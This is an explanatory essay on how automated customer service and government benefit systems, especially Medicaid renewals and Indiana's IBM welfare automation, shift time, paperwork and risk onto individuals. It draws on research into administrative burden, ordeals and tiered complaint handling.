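# How automated customer service and government systems shift time, paperwork and risk onto individuals

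## What automated systems ask of the people who use them

An automated counterparty is a machine that a person must deal with in place of an organisation's staff, such as a phone menu, a chatbot, an online identity check or a program that reads forms. Insurers, airlines, banks, tax offices and welfare agencies use these machines, largely to save staff time. Some of the work that staff did goes away, but some falls to the customer or citizen, who has to learn how the machine works, provide the proof it requires, correct its errors and sometimes find a way around it. Much of the research on this shift concerns government benefits, where someone who misses a step can lose health insurance or food money. A benefit renewal shows most of the ways this shift happens.

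### A Medicaid renewal, step by step

States run Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people with low incomes or disabilities, under federal rules. Enrollees must periodically show that they still qualify, a process called recertification or renewal. States renew some people using data they already hold. Everyone else has to return a form, usually once a year. The form averages 15 to 20 pages, according to the *Medicaid Renewals Playbook*, which the civic technology non-profit Code for America wrote for state agencies. From January 2027, 41 states will have to renew many of their adult enrollees every six months, according to *Medicaid and CHIP Eligibility, Enrollment, and Renewal Policies*, a survey of state officials (Brooks, Tolbert and colleagues, 2026).

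Pezzulo's *What Happened When I Tried to Renew Medicaid* (2026) describes renewing her teenager's coverage at a county office. Her account is angry and covers only one county, but several of her complaints match what Code for America collected across the country. Few renewals involve every automated system described below; Pezzulo, for example, did not encounter a chatbot.

An enrollee who does not understand the form may phone for help. A clerk would work out what the caller needed and which colleague could deal with it, but with a phone menu the caller has to do this by matching the problem to a list of options. Code for America found that some states' menus had no option for renewing, and that in some states the option for a given language did not lead to anyone who spoke it.

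Brooks and colleagues found that 13 states had AI chatbots answering questions on their Medicaid sites by January 2026. A caseworker who heard a muddled question could ask what the caller meant and open the file. With a chatbot, the person has to find wording that the program can match and then judge whether the answer fits their own case. This works well enough for general questions, but people with other questions can get stuck. *Glitchy Social Security chatbot faces backlash* (Tahir, 2025) opens with John McGing, who called the Social Security Administration, the federal pensions and disability agency, to ask how to prevent overpayments to his son that the government might later claw back. He got canned answers to other questions and could not reach a human. TIGTA (2026), the inspector general for the US tax authority, reported broken links and inadequate answers in the chatbot of the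 authority's debt-collection arm. It also asked for a Spanish version in which people could type their own questions, as they could in English.

To file online, the enrollee needs an account, and in about half the states that can mean an identity check. When Wisconsin launched a new public insurance programme in 1999, applicants signed the form in front of an eligibility worker. The online replacement is often a set of multiple-choice questions that software draws from the person's credit history, about past addresses, cars bought and former employers. *Remote Identity Proofing*, a paper from CBPP, a Washington research institute that favours wider access to benefits, reports that young people, immigrants and victims of identity theft can get stuck because they may have no usable credit file. In some cases an applicant who fails gets no help from the agency and has to phone the credit bureau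 and, if that does not work, prove their identity in person. Paper applicants skip the check because a signature under penalty of perjury is enough. Pezzulo never got as far as filing online because the portal rejected her Social Security number every time, however often she checked it.

The next step is submitting documents. The receptionist at Pezzulo's county office used to scan papers in front of visitors and give them a receipt. Visitors now fold their papers into a small envelope and push it into a drop box, which gives no receipt. Online, enrollees photograph each page themselves and, where the portal's size limit is too low, shrink the files, which Code for America says some people cannot work out how to do. Still, uploading seems to be one of the better steps. U.S. Digital Response's *Journeys and Experiences on the Path to Renewing Medicaid Health Coverage* (2024), which drew on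 interviews with families in several states, found that uploading mostly worked and that people were frustrated instead by not getting answers.

Pezzulo handed in a new tax return, and the next day she received a letter cancelling her child's coverage because the family earned too much. She appealed, and waited on hold for forty minutes to reach someone knowledgeable on the appeals hotline, who could not see the county's file. She then spent another forty-eight minutes getting through to the county, where an agent told her that the department had never received the return.

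### What to call the costs

Moynihan, Herd and Harvey (2014), in *Administrative Burden*, gave researchers the vocabulary for experiences of this kind. They divide the burden of dealing with an organisation into three kinds of cost. Learning costs are the effort of finding out what one is entitled to and how to ask for it, such as working out which of a state's several portals is the official one. Compliance costs are the time, money and effort spent on forms, documents, checks and waiting, such as Pezzulo's printing at the public library, trips downtown and hours on hold. Psychological costs are the stress, stigma and loss of control.

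Moynihan and colleagues found the strongest evidence for compliance costs. In one survey of people who did not take part in the US food stamp programme, 40% gave the paperwork as a reason. Evidence that stress and stigma keep people from claiming was weaker, partly because studies can seldom separate their effects from those of the paperwork. A burden is not necessarily a fault, since an income check makes work for the applicant but also keeps public money for those who qualify.

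Behavioural scientists also use the word "sludge" for friction that makes it harder for people to get what they want or are owed. Research on "administrative burden" began with citizens' dealings with the state, while research on sludge includes private firms. Martin, Delaney and Doyle (2022) aimed to connect the two in *Everyday Administrative Burdens and Inequality*. They asked 2,243 UK adults about their paperwork in ten areas of life, from tax and benefits to bills and returned goods, and estimated that it took about an hour a day. Participants found benefits, debt and tax the worst. The researchers also randomly gave participants an easier or a harder version of two imaginary tasks, one of which was claiming a refund on a phone bill. People were less likely to say they would finish the harder version, even with money at stake. Because these were stated intentions, the size of the effect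 in real life is uncertain. The results also don't show whether firms add such friction on purpose.

In the call-centre industry, the containment rate is the share of contacts that end inside the automated system without reaching staff. If a hundred people open a chatbot and sixty never reach a human, containment is 60%, even if only thirty-five of those sixty got what they needed and the other twenty-five gave up. Firms that sell or assess chatbots acknowledge this problem. Ada calls it a major blind spot, and Kaizo notes that a customer who gave up counts the same as one whose problem was solved. The Taxpayer Advocate Service, a watchdog inside the US tax authority, has pressed for measures that show whether the taxpayer's issue was resolved, not merely whether the taxpayer reached an agent or a bot.

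Escalation, the transfer of a person from the automated system to a member of staff, can fail. *Getting help*, guidance from the U.S. Digital Service, a federal technology team, describes front-line agents who cannot solve a problem and have no supervisor to pass it to. It advises states not to send transferred callers to the back of a second queue. Timing also matters. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, found that when staff took over only after software had detected a frustrated customer, ratings fell by 0.928 points and the rate at which customers had to try again rose by 6 percentage points. Some of that gap may reflect harder cases.

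### Four kinds of automated counterparty

Much more is at stake when a program stops someone's insurance than when a chatbot gives a poor answer, and grouping both as automated systems hides that difference.

| What the system does | Examples | What the person has to do | What a failure costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | Phone menus, voice bots, chatbots | Put the problem in terms the system can match | Time, and sometimes a wrong answer |
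| Verifies | Credit-history questions, face scans, password checks | Prove who they are | Access to that channel, though paper or an office visit may remain |
| Processes forms | Upload portals, software that reads payslips | Supply information in the required format | A lost or misread document, often without the person knowing |
| Decides | Eligibility systems that grant, refuse or stop a benefit | Accept the result or contest it | The benefit itself |

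Marie Noon's case belongs in the last row. *'I just wanted to give up'* (Pradhan, Liss and Wells, 2026) reports that Michigan denied her Medicaid coverage in 2025 because of an error in its benefits system, even though she was eligible. It took her months to get the denial reversed. Noon, a former bank manager who describes herself as tech-savvy, several times wanted to give up.

The line between processing and deciding is less clear than it looks in the table. Brooks and colleagues found that 44 states have systems that automatically close a case on or shortly after the renewal date if no renewal information has come in. The missed deadline is enough to close the case, without anyone judging the person ineligible. If the documents arrived on time but nobody has read them, the software can still end an eligible person's coverage. To guard against this, 38 states now flag incoming papers,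 however they arrive.

### Where the work goes

When an organisation automates a task, it may eliminate the work, shift it to the individual, or create new work through the system's errors. These outcomes are easy to confuse because they all look like savings in staff time at first.

Automation can eliminate work for both the public and staff. Wisconsin used data matches to confirm Medicaid applicants' citizenship, which saved many applicants from searching for a birth certificate and staff from doing the checking. A bot that correctly tells a caller when an office opens has much the same effect.

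Work shifts when the task remains but someone else has to do it. The clearest example again comes from Wisconsin, and it involved no computer. Soon after 2003, the state began requiring working applicants to take a form to their employer to show that they had no affordable insurance through the job. Officials expected enrolment to fall by 2 or 3%. Within a year it fell by 20% among children and 17.6% among parents, Moynihan and colleagues report. The officials concluded that very few applicants had such insurance, and that the form had mostly stopped eligible families, who did not know about it or were embarrassed to ask their boss. The state later took over the checking again. There was no comparison group, so other causes may have contributed, but both falls were more than five times the forecast.

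Digital forms also shift work onto applicants. *The accidental caseworker* (2021) followed single mothers in Denmark who applied for benefits after a divorce or separation, using observation, interviews and focus groups. The women had to learn tasks that professional caseworkers used to do and supply data in the formats the system required. Höglund Rydén, Hofmann and colleagues note in *Mitigating Administrative Burdens* (2024) that people who struggle with digital self-service turn to relatives and other third parties, whose hours nobody records.

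Errors create new work, such as Noon's months of pushback, or Pezzulo's appeal if the county did mislay her return. In Texas, federal auditors found that about 100,000 eligible people had lost Medicaid coverage because of system errors, KFF Health News reported. The organisation also takes on some of the extra work, since failed identity checks lead to more calls and office visits, as CBPP points out.

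Better software would eliminate the work that errors create, but it would remove little of the work that has shifted to users. Photographing payslips and choosing the right income category take time even when a portal works perfectly.

### When automation lightens the load

There is a good case for these systems, and some of the evidence comes from the same studies that document the burdens. Online services can stay open longer than offices. The Social Security Administration reports that it cut its website's scheduled downtime from 29 hours a week to none, whereas Pezzulo's drop box was open from eight to four on weekdays. Portals that accept phone photographs save people from having to fax, mail or deliver documents, and the best of them need no login, according to Code for America's *The Benefits Enrollment Field Guide*. Wisconsin prefilled its renewal forms with information applicants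 had already given, and by 2010 the internet had become the most popular way to apply there. Research that Moynihan and colleagues reviewed linked electronic applications to higher take-up of food stamps and of a tax credit for low earners. One person renewing Medicaid told U.S. Digital Response that she had expected a challenge, started answering questions, and "before I knew it, it was ok".

Applying online may also reduce stigma, because it is more anonymous than going to a welfare office. *The accidental caseworker* lists this anonymity among the gains for the Danish mothers, along with automatic data transfers. But it is doubtful that less stigma leads more people to claim. In an American field experiment, letters written to make a tax credit seem more respectable did not raise claims.

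The same system can ease burdens and add them, sometimes for the same person, and it is hard to say when it will do which. The outcome depends partly on design, and also on time and upkeep. Schwoerer (2025), in *The UX of bureaucracy*, argues that poor interfaces add burdens to services that digital tools would otherwise make easier to reach. According to *Digitalization and administrative burdens*, when Denmark made digital self-service mandatory for pensions and parental leave, burdens rose for many citizens at first, then fell as the agency automated more steps and studied where people got stuck.

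How much of the paperwork is left to applicants also seems to depend on who already holds the information. Where an agency can look up an applicant's wages in a database, automation can remove the form. Code for America lists proof of income among the largest difficulties in the renewal form, especially for people without an ordinary employer. A writer whose readers pay her through PayPal, for example, has to assemble that proof herself.

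## Why an organisation may gain when its interface is hard to use

A procedure that wastes people's time can help the organisation that runs it and, under some conditions, the public. The argument that it can help the public came first, from economists writing about welfare benefits.

### When a hurdle directs help to the right people

Governments give out benefits without being able to see who needs them most. An official can check a payslip, but undeclared earnings and pain are much harder to verify. Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, argued that a hurdle can reveal some of this hidden information, because people with more to gain will put up with more to get it. They called such a hurdle an ordeal. It takes applicants time or effort that produces nothing in itself but affects who goes on to claim.

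In their example, a payment would give one person 100 units of wellbeing and another only 10. If claiming takes 11 units of effort, the first person claims and gains 89 overall, while the second doesn't claim because it would leave them worse off. Paying both people with no hurdle would have produced 110 units, so the saved payment has to produce at least 21 units elsewhere to make up the difference. If it goes to another person who would gain 100 and also spends 11 on claiming, the two payments together produce 178.

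An ordeal may also be fairer than a fee. Losing $50 hurts a poor person more than a rich one, whereas a day's wait may burden both about equally, as Eyal and Herlitz (2020) point out in *Symposium*, their introduction to a set of papers on the ethics of ordeals. They also list the objections that long forms are harder for non-native speakers and that relatives often take on part of the burden, for example by driving an elderly parent to a distant clinic. Julie Rose, a contributor, objects that some people have much less free time than others, so a day's wait does not burden everyone equally.

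Whether a hurdle keeps out the right people depends on who finds it hardest. Nichols and Zeckhauser stated that it must be substantially harder for impostors than for the intended recipients, and that any real scheme would still turn away some of the people it was meant for. Suppose the person who would gain 100 is ill and has no computer, so the form takes them 120 units of effort, while the person who would gain 10 can fill it in with 5. The form then keeps out the first and lets in the second. In *Strategic sorting*, Zeckhauser (2020) concluded that queues sort people well if everyone minds waiting about equally, but badly otherwise. He cites Canadian patients awaiting treatment for eating disorders, who were more likely to drop out the longer they waited. Some of those who missed treatment had the riskiest medical histories.

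*Self-Targeting*, by Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, reports a randomised experiment in an Indonesian cash-transfer programme. In some villages people had to apply, and in others officials visited candidates and automatically enrolled those who qualified. Targeting was substantially better in the villages where people had to take on the small burden of applying. But the 2013 working paper on the same experiment warned that, in theory, the effect could go either way, since a rich person loses more money by spending an hour on an application, while a poor person may lose more wellbeing.

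Barriers to claiming benefits can deter people who need the money more. Naik (2025), in *Mental Health and the Targeting of Social Assistance*, studied a Dutch reform that made the country's main income support harder to get. New claims by people with poor mental health fell by 10% relative to those by people with good mental health. Naik estimates that people with poor mental health needed the money twice as much and found the barriers 64% more burdensome. Comparing claim rates alone would not have revealed this, because about 60% of eligible people claimed in both groups. Among people with poor mental health, greater need raised claims about as much as the greater burden lowered them.

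*Who Is Screened Out* examined the closing of Social Security field offices, where Americans could get help with disability claims. Applications in the surrounding areas fell by 10% but the number of recipients fell by 16%, so the closures must have disproportionately put off people who would have qualified. Who is put off may also depend on when the hurdle comes. In Indiana, automated processing put off less needy people at application and needier ones at recertification.

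Even an ordeal that sorts people as intended may save little money. Mark Shepard and Myles Wagner found that minor hassles cut enrolment in health insurance by about 33%, according to a summary from the Harvard Kennedy School. The people who dropped out were younger and healthier, as the theory predicts, and cost 44% less to insure than those who stayed. Including them would therefore lower the average cost by about 15%.

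### The two-tier complaints desk

A firm's complaints desk, like a benefits office, pays money to people who ask for it, but the firm has a direct interest in paying less. In *Why Customer Service Frustrates Consumers*, Dukes and Zhu (2019) built a mathematical model of how the layout of customer service can help a firm pay less.

In Dukes and Zhu's model, a firm deals with dissatisfied customers whose complaints may be serious, minor or false. Level 1 agents take every call, but the firm limits what they may offer. Only a Level 2 agent, such as a manager, can offer more, and reaching one takes extra time and causes irritation, which Dukes and Zhu call hassle costs. After hearing the first offer, a customer has to judge whether what a manager might add is worth the trouble. For a small complaint it often isn't, so the customer settles or gives up. Customers with large complaints are more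 likely to go on.

*Why is customer service so bad?* (2019), an article for general readers, gives an example from the two researchers' interviews with call-centre managers. An Indian call centre that served a seller of language courses did not let its Level 1 agents give refunds, though they could replace an item or look up an order. Customers who insisted on a refund had to ring the American headquarters during business hours.

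The firm gains because fewer people escalate modest claims or pursue false ones. This gain does not depend on saving wages. Dukes and Zhu argue that some firms would profit from hassle even if removing it cost them nothing, and the Star Tribune's *'Your call is important to us'* (2020), which interviewed Zhu, describes the saved labour as a "collateral benefit". *Exploiting Hassle Costs by Tiered Customer Complaint Management* (Dukes, 2016), an early summary of the model, states that tiers are profitable only if customers' hassle costs are high enough, and that firms give Level 1 agents more authority for expensive products. Larger hassle costs also lead to higher prices, so customers who hate complaining do not get a discount.

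The model shows that hassle can be profitable, but there is little evidence on how often firms create it for that reason. Although the researchers looked at over a dozen companies in finance, technology and travel, Zhu told the Star Tribune that they relied on anecdotes and published reports and did not measure customer service across industries.

Both levels in the model are people, but a phone menu or chatbot could fill the first, with the firm writing the limit into the software. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) simulated complaint handling with an AI agent whose instructions let it offer up to $200 in goodwill credit per case, a refund up to the price paid and compensation up to the amount claimed. That is far more than staff at the Indian call centre could offer, so automating the first tier need not mean setting a low limit.

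Software could also make the tiers more effective. Zhu said he knew of firms that used AI to detect callers' emotions: "They will only transfer you when you are about to explode." If firms do this, they can keep each caller in the first tier for about as long as that caller will tolerate, which they cannot do with a fixed menu.

### A worked example

The following illustration is the author's own. The numbers are invented, and the set-up is much simpler than Dukes and Zhu's.

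Suppose a firm owes 1,000 customers $40 each. When staff answer the phone, the time and annoyance of claiming are equivalent to losing between $0 and $20, with customers spread evenly over that range. Everyone claims, since even the most inconvenienced customer ends up $20 ahead. The firm then makes customers go through an automated system before they reach staff, and the range widens to between $0 and $60. The third of customers whose hassle would exceed $40 give up.

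| | Staff answer | Automated first tier |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who claim | 1,000 | about 667 |
| Refunds the firm pays | $40,000 | about $26,667 |
| Refunds the firm keeps | $0 | about $13,333 |
| Hassle borne by those who claim | $10,000 | about $13,333 |
| What customers gain, after hassle | $30,000 | about $13,333 |

Customers now bear the $13,333 in lost refunds plus about $13,333 of hassle. Total hassle has risen by only a third, because the people who would have found the system worst no longer use it. Customers are about $16,667 worse off than before, but only $3,333 of that is extra hassle, so a firm that measured only the time customers spent on claims would miss most of the harm.

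The firm's $13,333 does not include any saving on wages, so the firm would gain even if the automated system cost somewhat more to run than the staff did. Under Zeckhauser's test, a phone menu is a burden but not an ordeal if the organisation saves more on staff than callers would pay to reach a human, because the menu then saves resources overall. These customers would together pay up to $16,667 to have the staff back, so the firm would need to save more than that in wages to meet this test.

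Everyone in the example has an equally good claim, so the customers who give up are those who find the system hardest to deal with. Dukes and Zhu suggest that women, African Americans and Latinos may face higher hassle costs on average, in which case a tiered system would leave them with smaller payouts. With the automated tier in place, two-thirds of customers would abandon a $20 refund, but none would abandon a $60 refund.

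### Burdens as policy by other means

A government can use the same mechanism to spend less, or to keep people out, without openly changing who qualifies, as Herd and Moynihan argue in *Administrative Burden: Policymaking by Other Means* (2018).

American immigration policy before the Second World War is a stark case. The United States allowed about 26,000 German immigrants a year, but about two-thirds of the places went unused from 1932 to 1938. Jewish applicants had to show that they would not need public support, while German officials were confiscating more and more of their property. They also needed police, prison and military records from the government that was persecuting them. These requirements could keep applicants out without Congress having to vote to exclude them. In 1940 an assistant secretary of state, Breckinridge Long, wrote a memo on how to obstruct visas.

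Legislators have to defend a cut to a benefit, but requiring applicants to submit an extra document can pass for routine administration. Moynihan, introducing a later collection of research, adds that state-level hurdles attract less attention than federal ones. He says Florida and North Carolina made it harder to apply for unemployment insurance in order to spend less. About 10% of unemployed people in North Carolina receive the benefit, compared with 57% in New Jersey, though different eligibility rules probably explain some of the gap.

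The Affordable Care Act, the 2010 law that expanded health insurance, complicates the argument. States that opposed the law used administrative procedures to make enrolment difficult. But the Obama administration wanted people to enrol and still launched a disastrous federal website, and states that supported the law struggled too. Herd and Moynihan conclude that burdens depend on both political will and administrative capacity. A bad website alone is therefore weak evidence that a government wants to keep people from enrolling.

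### Telling intent from neglect

The most ordinary rival explanation is cost cutting. An organisation that replaces receptionists with a phone menu may only want a lower wage bill, and may never have asked how much the change burdens callers. Zeckhauser thinks this is common in health care, where managers track staff costs to the dollar but do not try to estimate the burden of an ordeal. He writes that many ordeals are simply by-products of badly planned arrangements. Customers often suspect that a bot is there for the firm's benefit, but their suspicion does not establish what the firm intended.

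Fraud control is a more respectable motive, and often a real one. *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce* (2026), based on interviews with merchants and platform workers, describes platforms whose software makes the first offer and passes a case to a worker only if the customer rejects that offer. Workers are supposed to handle the riskiest requests, those for a refund without a return. Such checks may still burden honest customers. Herd and Moynihan ask how many eligible people a government should be willing to exclude for each fraud it prevents, and doubt that ten or a hundred would be acceptable. Where there is little fraud to prevent, they think it fair to conclude that the tacit aim is to limit access.

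Targets can also produce hassle that nobody planned. If managers judge a chatbot by its containment rate, the share of conversations that never reach a human agent, its developers have a reason to make escalation hard, and customers who give up improve the figures. Pay can create a similar incentive. Directly's *Customer Service Reinvented*, a sales page for a service that uses outside experts to answer customers, says the experts earn money only when an issue is handled without an agent. This may encourage them to keep cases they should pass on, depending on what the company counts as handled.

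These explanations lead one to expect different things. The table sets out the author's inferences, and one organisation may well fit several rows.

| Explanation | Where the hassle should appear | What managers should do when they learn that people give up |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting payouts | On refunds and claims, while buying stays easy | Leave it alone, or budget for the saving |
| Cutting staff costs | On whatever takes up most staff time | Weigh lost customers against wages |
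| Poor design or low capacity | Anywhere, including places where it loses the organisation money | Fix it once they have the money and skill |
| Fraud control | On the claims most likely to be false | Look for checks that put off fewer honest people |
| Containment targets | Where a person asks for staff | Nothing, because the figures look good |

Companies were making it easier than ever to buy, while nearly eight in ten people who had complained were unhappy with the result, according to a 2017 Arizona State University study cited by the Star Tribune. Firms may be making complaints hard on purpose, but a firm that only wanted to save money would also spend on its sales pages first, since they bring in revenue.

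Internal documents are much better evidence of intent. Long's memo is one example. Others would be a budget that counted on savings from people failing to complete a form, or a trial in which a firm tested two menus and kept the one that led to fewer refunds. How an organisation responds to bad results is also evidence. Wisconsin eventually took back the work it had shifted through its employer form, after enrolment fell much further than officials had forecast. That looks more like a mistake than a plan. An agency that knew about such a fall and kept the form would be choosing lower enrolment, whatever it had first intended.

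### What limits the gain

Firms that annoy their customers can lose them. In the worked example, the firm keeps $40 from each person who gives up. If one in ten of those people stops being a customer, the firm loses money overall when each departing customer would have brought in more than $400 in future profit. A bank or a phone company could plausibly lose that much per customer, unlike a souvenir shop.

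In a summary from the University of Minnesota, Zhu says that firms that depend on keeping customers for years use fewer tiers of customer service and offer more redress, though they probably recover the cost through higher prices. Firms still competing for market share also tend to treat complaints well. Zhu named Amazon as an example and predicted that its service would get worse once it focused on profit. The pressure to treat customers well is weaker where they have few alternatives. Dukes and Zhu point to United Airlines, which lost no noticeable market share after a 2017 video showed a passenger being dragged off a flight.

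Zeckhauser notes that dentists impose much milder ordeals than most doctors do. Americans wait an average of seven days for a dentist's appointment. He suggests this is partly because insurance usually covers less of a dental bill. A dentist who puts off a patient therefore loses more of their own income.

Public agencies are at the far end of this range. Someone who gives up on a Medicaid renewal cannot take the claim to a rival agency, and the state's spending goes down. Zeckhauser observes that agencies tend to give more weight to their own budgets than to the burdens on the people they serve. Agencies answer to voters, legislators and courts instead of a market, and the pressure from these groups is uneven.

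Social Security pensions are the clearest evidence that a monopoly can be easy to deal with. After the attacks of September 2001, bereaved families could claim survivors' payments with a phone call and a simple form, and the first cheques went out on 3 October. Take-up of the pension is close to 100%, compared with 42 to 52% for Temporary Assistance for Needy Families, a cash benefit for poor families. Nearly every American expects to draw the pension, so politicians have a strong reason to keep it simple. The agency's task is also easier because claimants do not have to document their lifetime earnings.

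## What happened when states automated welfare claims

To learn who gives up when a benefit becomes harder to claim, researchers can compare people affected by a change with similar people elsewhere. They can do this when a state automates some counties before others, or when an agency closes only some of its offices. Researchers call this a natural experiment, and they need it because theory alone cannot settle the question and governments seldom automate a service for a randomly chosen group. The most thorough comparison of this kind in welfare comes from Indiana.

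### Indiana replaces its caseworkers

Before 2007, a family applying for benefits in Indiana had its own caseworker at the county office, who met them in person and guided them through the process. Governor Mitch Daniels considered the welfare system wasteful, slow and prone to fraud. The state had recently caught a caseworker and members of a church congregation taking $62,000 in food stamps and cash aid. But Wu and Meyer (2023) point out in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* that Indiana's error rates for food stamps, though slightly above the national average, were lower than those in neighbouring Ohio and Michigan.

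In December 2006 Indiana awarded IBM a ten-year contract worth $1.3 billion ($1.16 billion according to The Nation) to process applications and renewals. About 1,500 of the welfare agency's 2,200 employees moved to IBM's call centres. From October 2007, people in the first counties applied online or by phone instead of meeting someone at the county office. State officials still made the final decisions, but families no longer had one person handling their case. Staff took tasks from a computerised queue, and callers spoke to a different operator each time.

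The call centres soon had tens of thousands of unanswered calls. Because IBM wanted every record in electronic form, clients had to resubmit documents that existed only on paper. About 11,000 documents were waiting for processing in December 2007, and by early 2009 nearly 283,000 had gone missing. A single missing document was enough for a denial. Staff often treated a mistake on a form as a refusal to cooperate, and the notices that followed never identified the mistake. Operators who had fallen behind sometimes recommended a denial to make their processing times look better.

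Wu and Meyer draw much of this account from court papers and from *Automating Inequality*, Virginia Eubanks's 2018 book, which is highly critical of the system. Indiana and IBM were suing each other, so the state had reason to describe the failures at their worst. But some individual cases are hard to dismiss. One woman missed her renewal interview because she was in hospital with terminal cancer. She phoned the call centre to explain, but still lost her benefits.

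### Comparing the counties

IBM's system reached 12 Indiana counties in October 2007, 27 more in March 2008 and another 20 in May 2008. Officials halted the expansion in January 2009 because the system was performing so badly, and ended the contract that December. By then 59 of the state's 92 counties, with 48% of its caseload, had switched. Wu and Meyer used 31 of the 33 counties that never switched for comparison, leaving out the two that contain Indianapolis and part of the Chicago area because they were too different from the rest.

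The automated counties were poorer and more rural, so comparing enrolment levels would have been misleading. Wu and Meyer compared changes instead. Their basic equation is:

log(enrolment) = county effect + month effect + β × automated + population controls + error

The county effect accounts for lasting differences between counties, such as a higher poverty rate. The month effect accounts for changes that affected the whole state at once, which mattered because the Great Recession was pushing enrolment up everywhere. β is the remaining gap that opened between the automated counties and the others after the switch. In some automated counties food stamp enrolment fell only slightly, but it was rising elsewhere, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have understated the loss.

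The comparison is valid only if the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. Their food stamp enrolment had followed nearly the same trend for 18 years before the change, and their unemployment rates rose and fell together afterwards. Using counties across the state border as an additional comparison gave similar results.

The main data were benefit records for nearly 3 million recipients, which Wu and Meyer linked to federal tax records.

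| | Food stamps | Cash aid (TANF) | Medicaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often recipients had to renew | Every 6 to 12 months | Every 6 months | Every 12 months |
| Fall in enrolment after one year | 15% | 24% | 4% |
| Average fall over three years | 10.1% | 19.0% | 2.8% |
| Rise in the share leaving each month | 0.74 points | 1.05 points | 0.04 points, too small to tell from zero |
| Gap four years after the system ended | 3%, not statistically significant | None | 2% |

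The percentages for the larger falls are slightly too high because Wu and Meyer read β directly as a percentage, which is accurate only for small changes. Their three-year β for cash aid, −0.1895, is a fall of about 17%, not 19%. The one-year figures appear to come from the same kind of estimate, in which case the 24% would be nearer 21% and the 15% nearer 14%.

The Medicaid result is much less secure than those for food stamps and cash aid. It was no longer statistically significant when Wu and Meyer allowed for the possibility that enrolment in neighbouring counties moved together. They also checked programmes that IBM did not handle. Enrolment in Social Security pensions and in Medicare, the insurance for older people, hardly changed in the automated counties relative to the rest, but enrolment in Supplemental Security Income, a cash benefit for poor people who are old or disabled, fell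 by 2 to 3%. Wu and Meyer suggest this happened because caseworkers had been telling people about the benefit. The automated counties may also have been drifting away from the others for unrelated reasons. A drift of that size could explain the entire Medicaid result, though not the falls in food stamps and cash aid.

### Why recertification did so much of the damage

New enrolments fell by similar amounts in all three programmes, but the rate at which people left differed. Each month, about seven more food stamp recipients in every thousand left than would have otherwise, as did about ten or eleven more cash aid recipients in every thousand. The rate for Medicaid barely changed.

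Differences between recipients explain little of why enrolment fell more in cash aid than in food stamps or Medicaid. Cash aid recipients are poorer and may find bureaucracy harder to deal with, but Wu and Meyer found a gap even among people who were receiving all three benefits when the system arrived and dealt with the same call centres. Over the next three years, these people's enrolment fell by 11.5% in cash aid and 4.2% in food stamps, but barely changed in Medicaid. Procedures explain more of the gap, since people on cash aid had to renew twice as often as people on Medicaid and report every change in income in between. Medicaid recipients may also have had more help, because hospitals that want to be paid have a reason to get their patients insured.

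Cash aid cases that included an adult fell by more than cases covering only children. Adults faced work requirements and had to document their earnings, while child-only cases had little or no income to document.

The date of a renewal interview can affect whether people keep their benefits. *Program Recertification Costs* (Homonoff and Somerville, 2021) studied food stamp recipients who had to attend one. Those with later interview dates had less time to reschedule if they missed the interview, and were 22% less likely to recertify successfully. Most who lost benefits this way soon got them back, but a quarter were still without them more than a year later.

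### Who was lost

To see whom the system deterred, Wu and Meyer compared incomes using tax records from before the switch, so losing benefits could not have affected them. In the automated counties, people who newly joined food stamps had incomes 8.9% lower than the comparison counties would predict, and were 6.7% more likely to have a disability in the household. This means the system mainly deterred better-off applicants, as ordeal theory says such burdens should.

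The people who left were also needier than the comparison counties would predict. Their incomes were 7.9% lower, their disability rate was 5.1% higher, and they had been receiving food stamps for longer. So the system kept out less needy applicants but removed needier recipients at renewal. These effects partly cancel out in the average. The people who remained on food stamps were slightly poorer than before, which makes the system look mildly beneficial. The pattern for cash aid and Medicaid was similar but noisier.

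Wu and Meyer's explanation is that paperwork deters both people who need a benefit only a little, who may not bother with a long application, and people who need it badly, who may be too ill or overwhelmed to deal with a lost document. People with little need are common among first-time applicants but tend to leave before many renewals come up, so a larger share of those renewing are in lasting difficulty.

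Some of those kept out were probably not eligible. The share of food stamp cases that received too much money fell sharply in Indiana after 2008 compared with the country as a whole. The state wanted to reduce fraud and error and may have done so, but the figure covers all of Indiana, including the counties that never switched.

### Why Medicaid enrolment stayed down

Four years after Indiana scrapped the system, enrolment in cash aid had recovered completely, but Medicaid enrolment in the automated counties was still 2% lower than elsewhere. Wu and Meyer do not establish why Medicaid enrolment stayed lower. They attribute the recovery in cash aid to its lifetime limit, because most people on the programme in 2007 would have left by then anyway and new applicants had taken their places.

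In Indiana, 76% of people who joined Medicaid were still enrolled a year later, compared with 30% of those who joined cash aid. Someone wrongly removed from Medicaid might otherwise have stayed for years, so the gap in enrollment would take longer to close unless they reapplied. Some may not have reapplied because they believed the refusal was correct or because they felt well at the time. This explanation fits the figures, but a lasting 2% gap could also come from counties drifting apart for unrelated reasons, which may also explain the fall in Supplemental Security Income.

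Enrolment records also leave out the time and paperwork of people who kept their benefits, many of whom must have spent hours on hold or sent the same papers twice. The burden on Indiana's claimants was therefore greater than the fall in enrolment shows, by an amount this kind of study cannot estimate.

The evidence from Indiana doesn't isolate the effect of automation, because the state introduced online forms, moved the work to a private company, took away personal caseworkers and ran short of capacity at the same time. A well-run version of the same system might have done much less harm.

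### Losing an office without gaining any software

Social Security office closures help isolate one part of that package, the loss of in-person help. When the Social Security Administration closed field offices, it did not introduce a new automated system for the people nearby. In *Who Is Screened Out* (2019), Deshpande and Li compared disability claims in areas where an office had closed with claims in areas whose office closed later, to estimate what would have happened without a closure.

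The 10% fall in applications and the 16% fall in recipients both persisted. Suppose 1,000 people in an area applied each year before the closure and 500 succeeded, while afterwards 900 applied and 420 succeeded. If the only effect was to keep 100 people from applying, 80 of them would have qualified, compared with the usual half of applicants. Alternatively, some people may still have applied but, without help, made a weaker case and lost.

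The losses were largest among people with little education and people with moderately severe conditions. Those with the most severe conditions may have had claims that were easier to prove. Deshpande and Li found that crowding at the neighbouring offices, which had to take on the extra visitors, contributed more to the losses than longer journeys did.

Indiana's call centres had the same problem on a larger scale. In both places people could still reach a human in principle, but there were too few staff for everyone who needed help. Much of the harm people blame on automation may come from the staff cuts that accompany it, and a state that bought good software and kept its caseworkers could have a different result.

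### Errors in unemployment insurance

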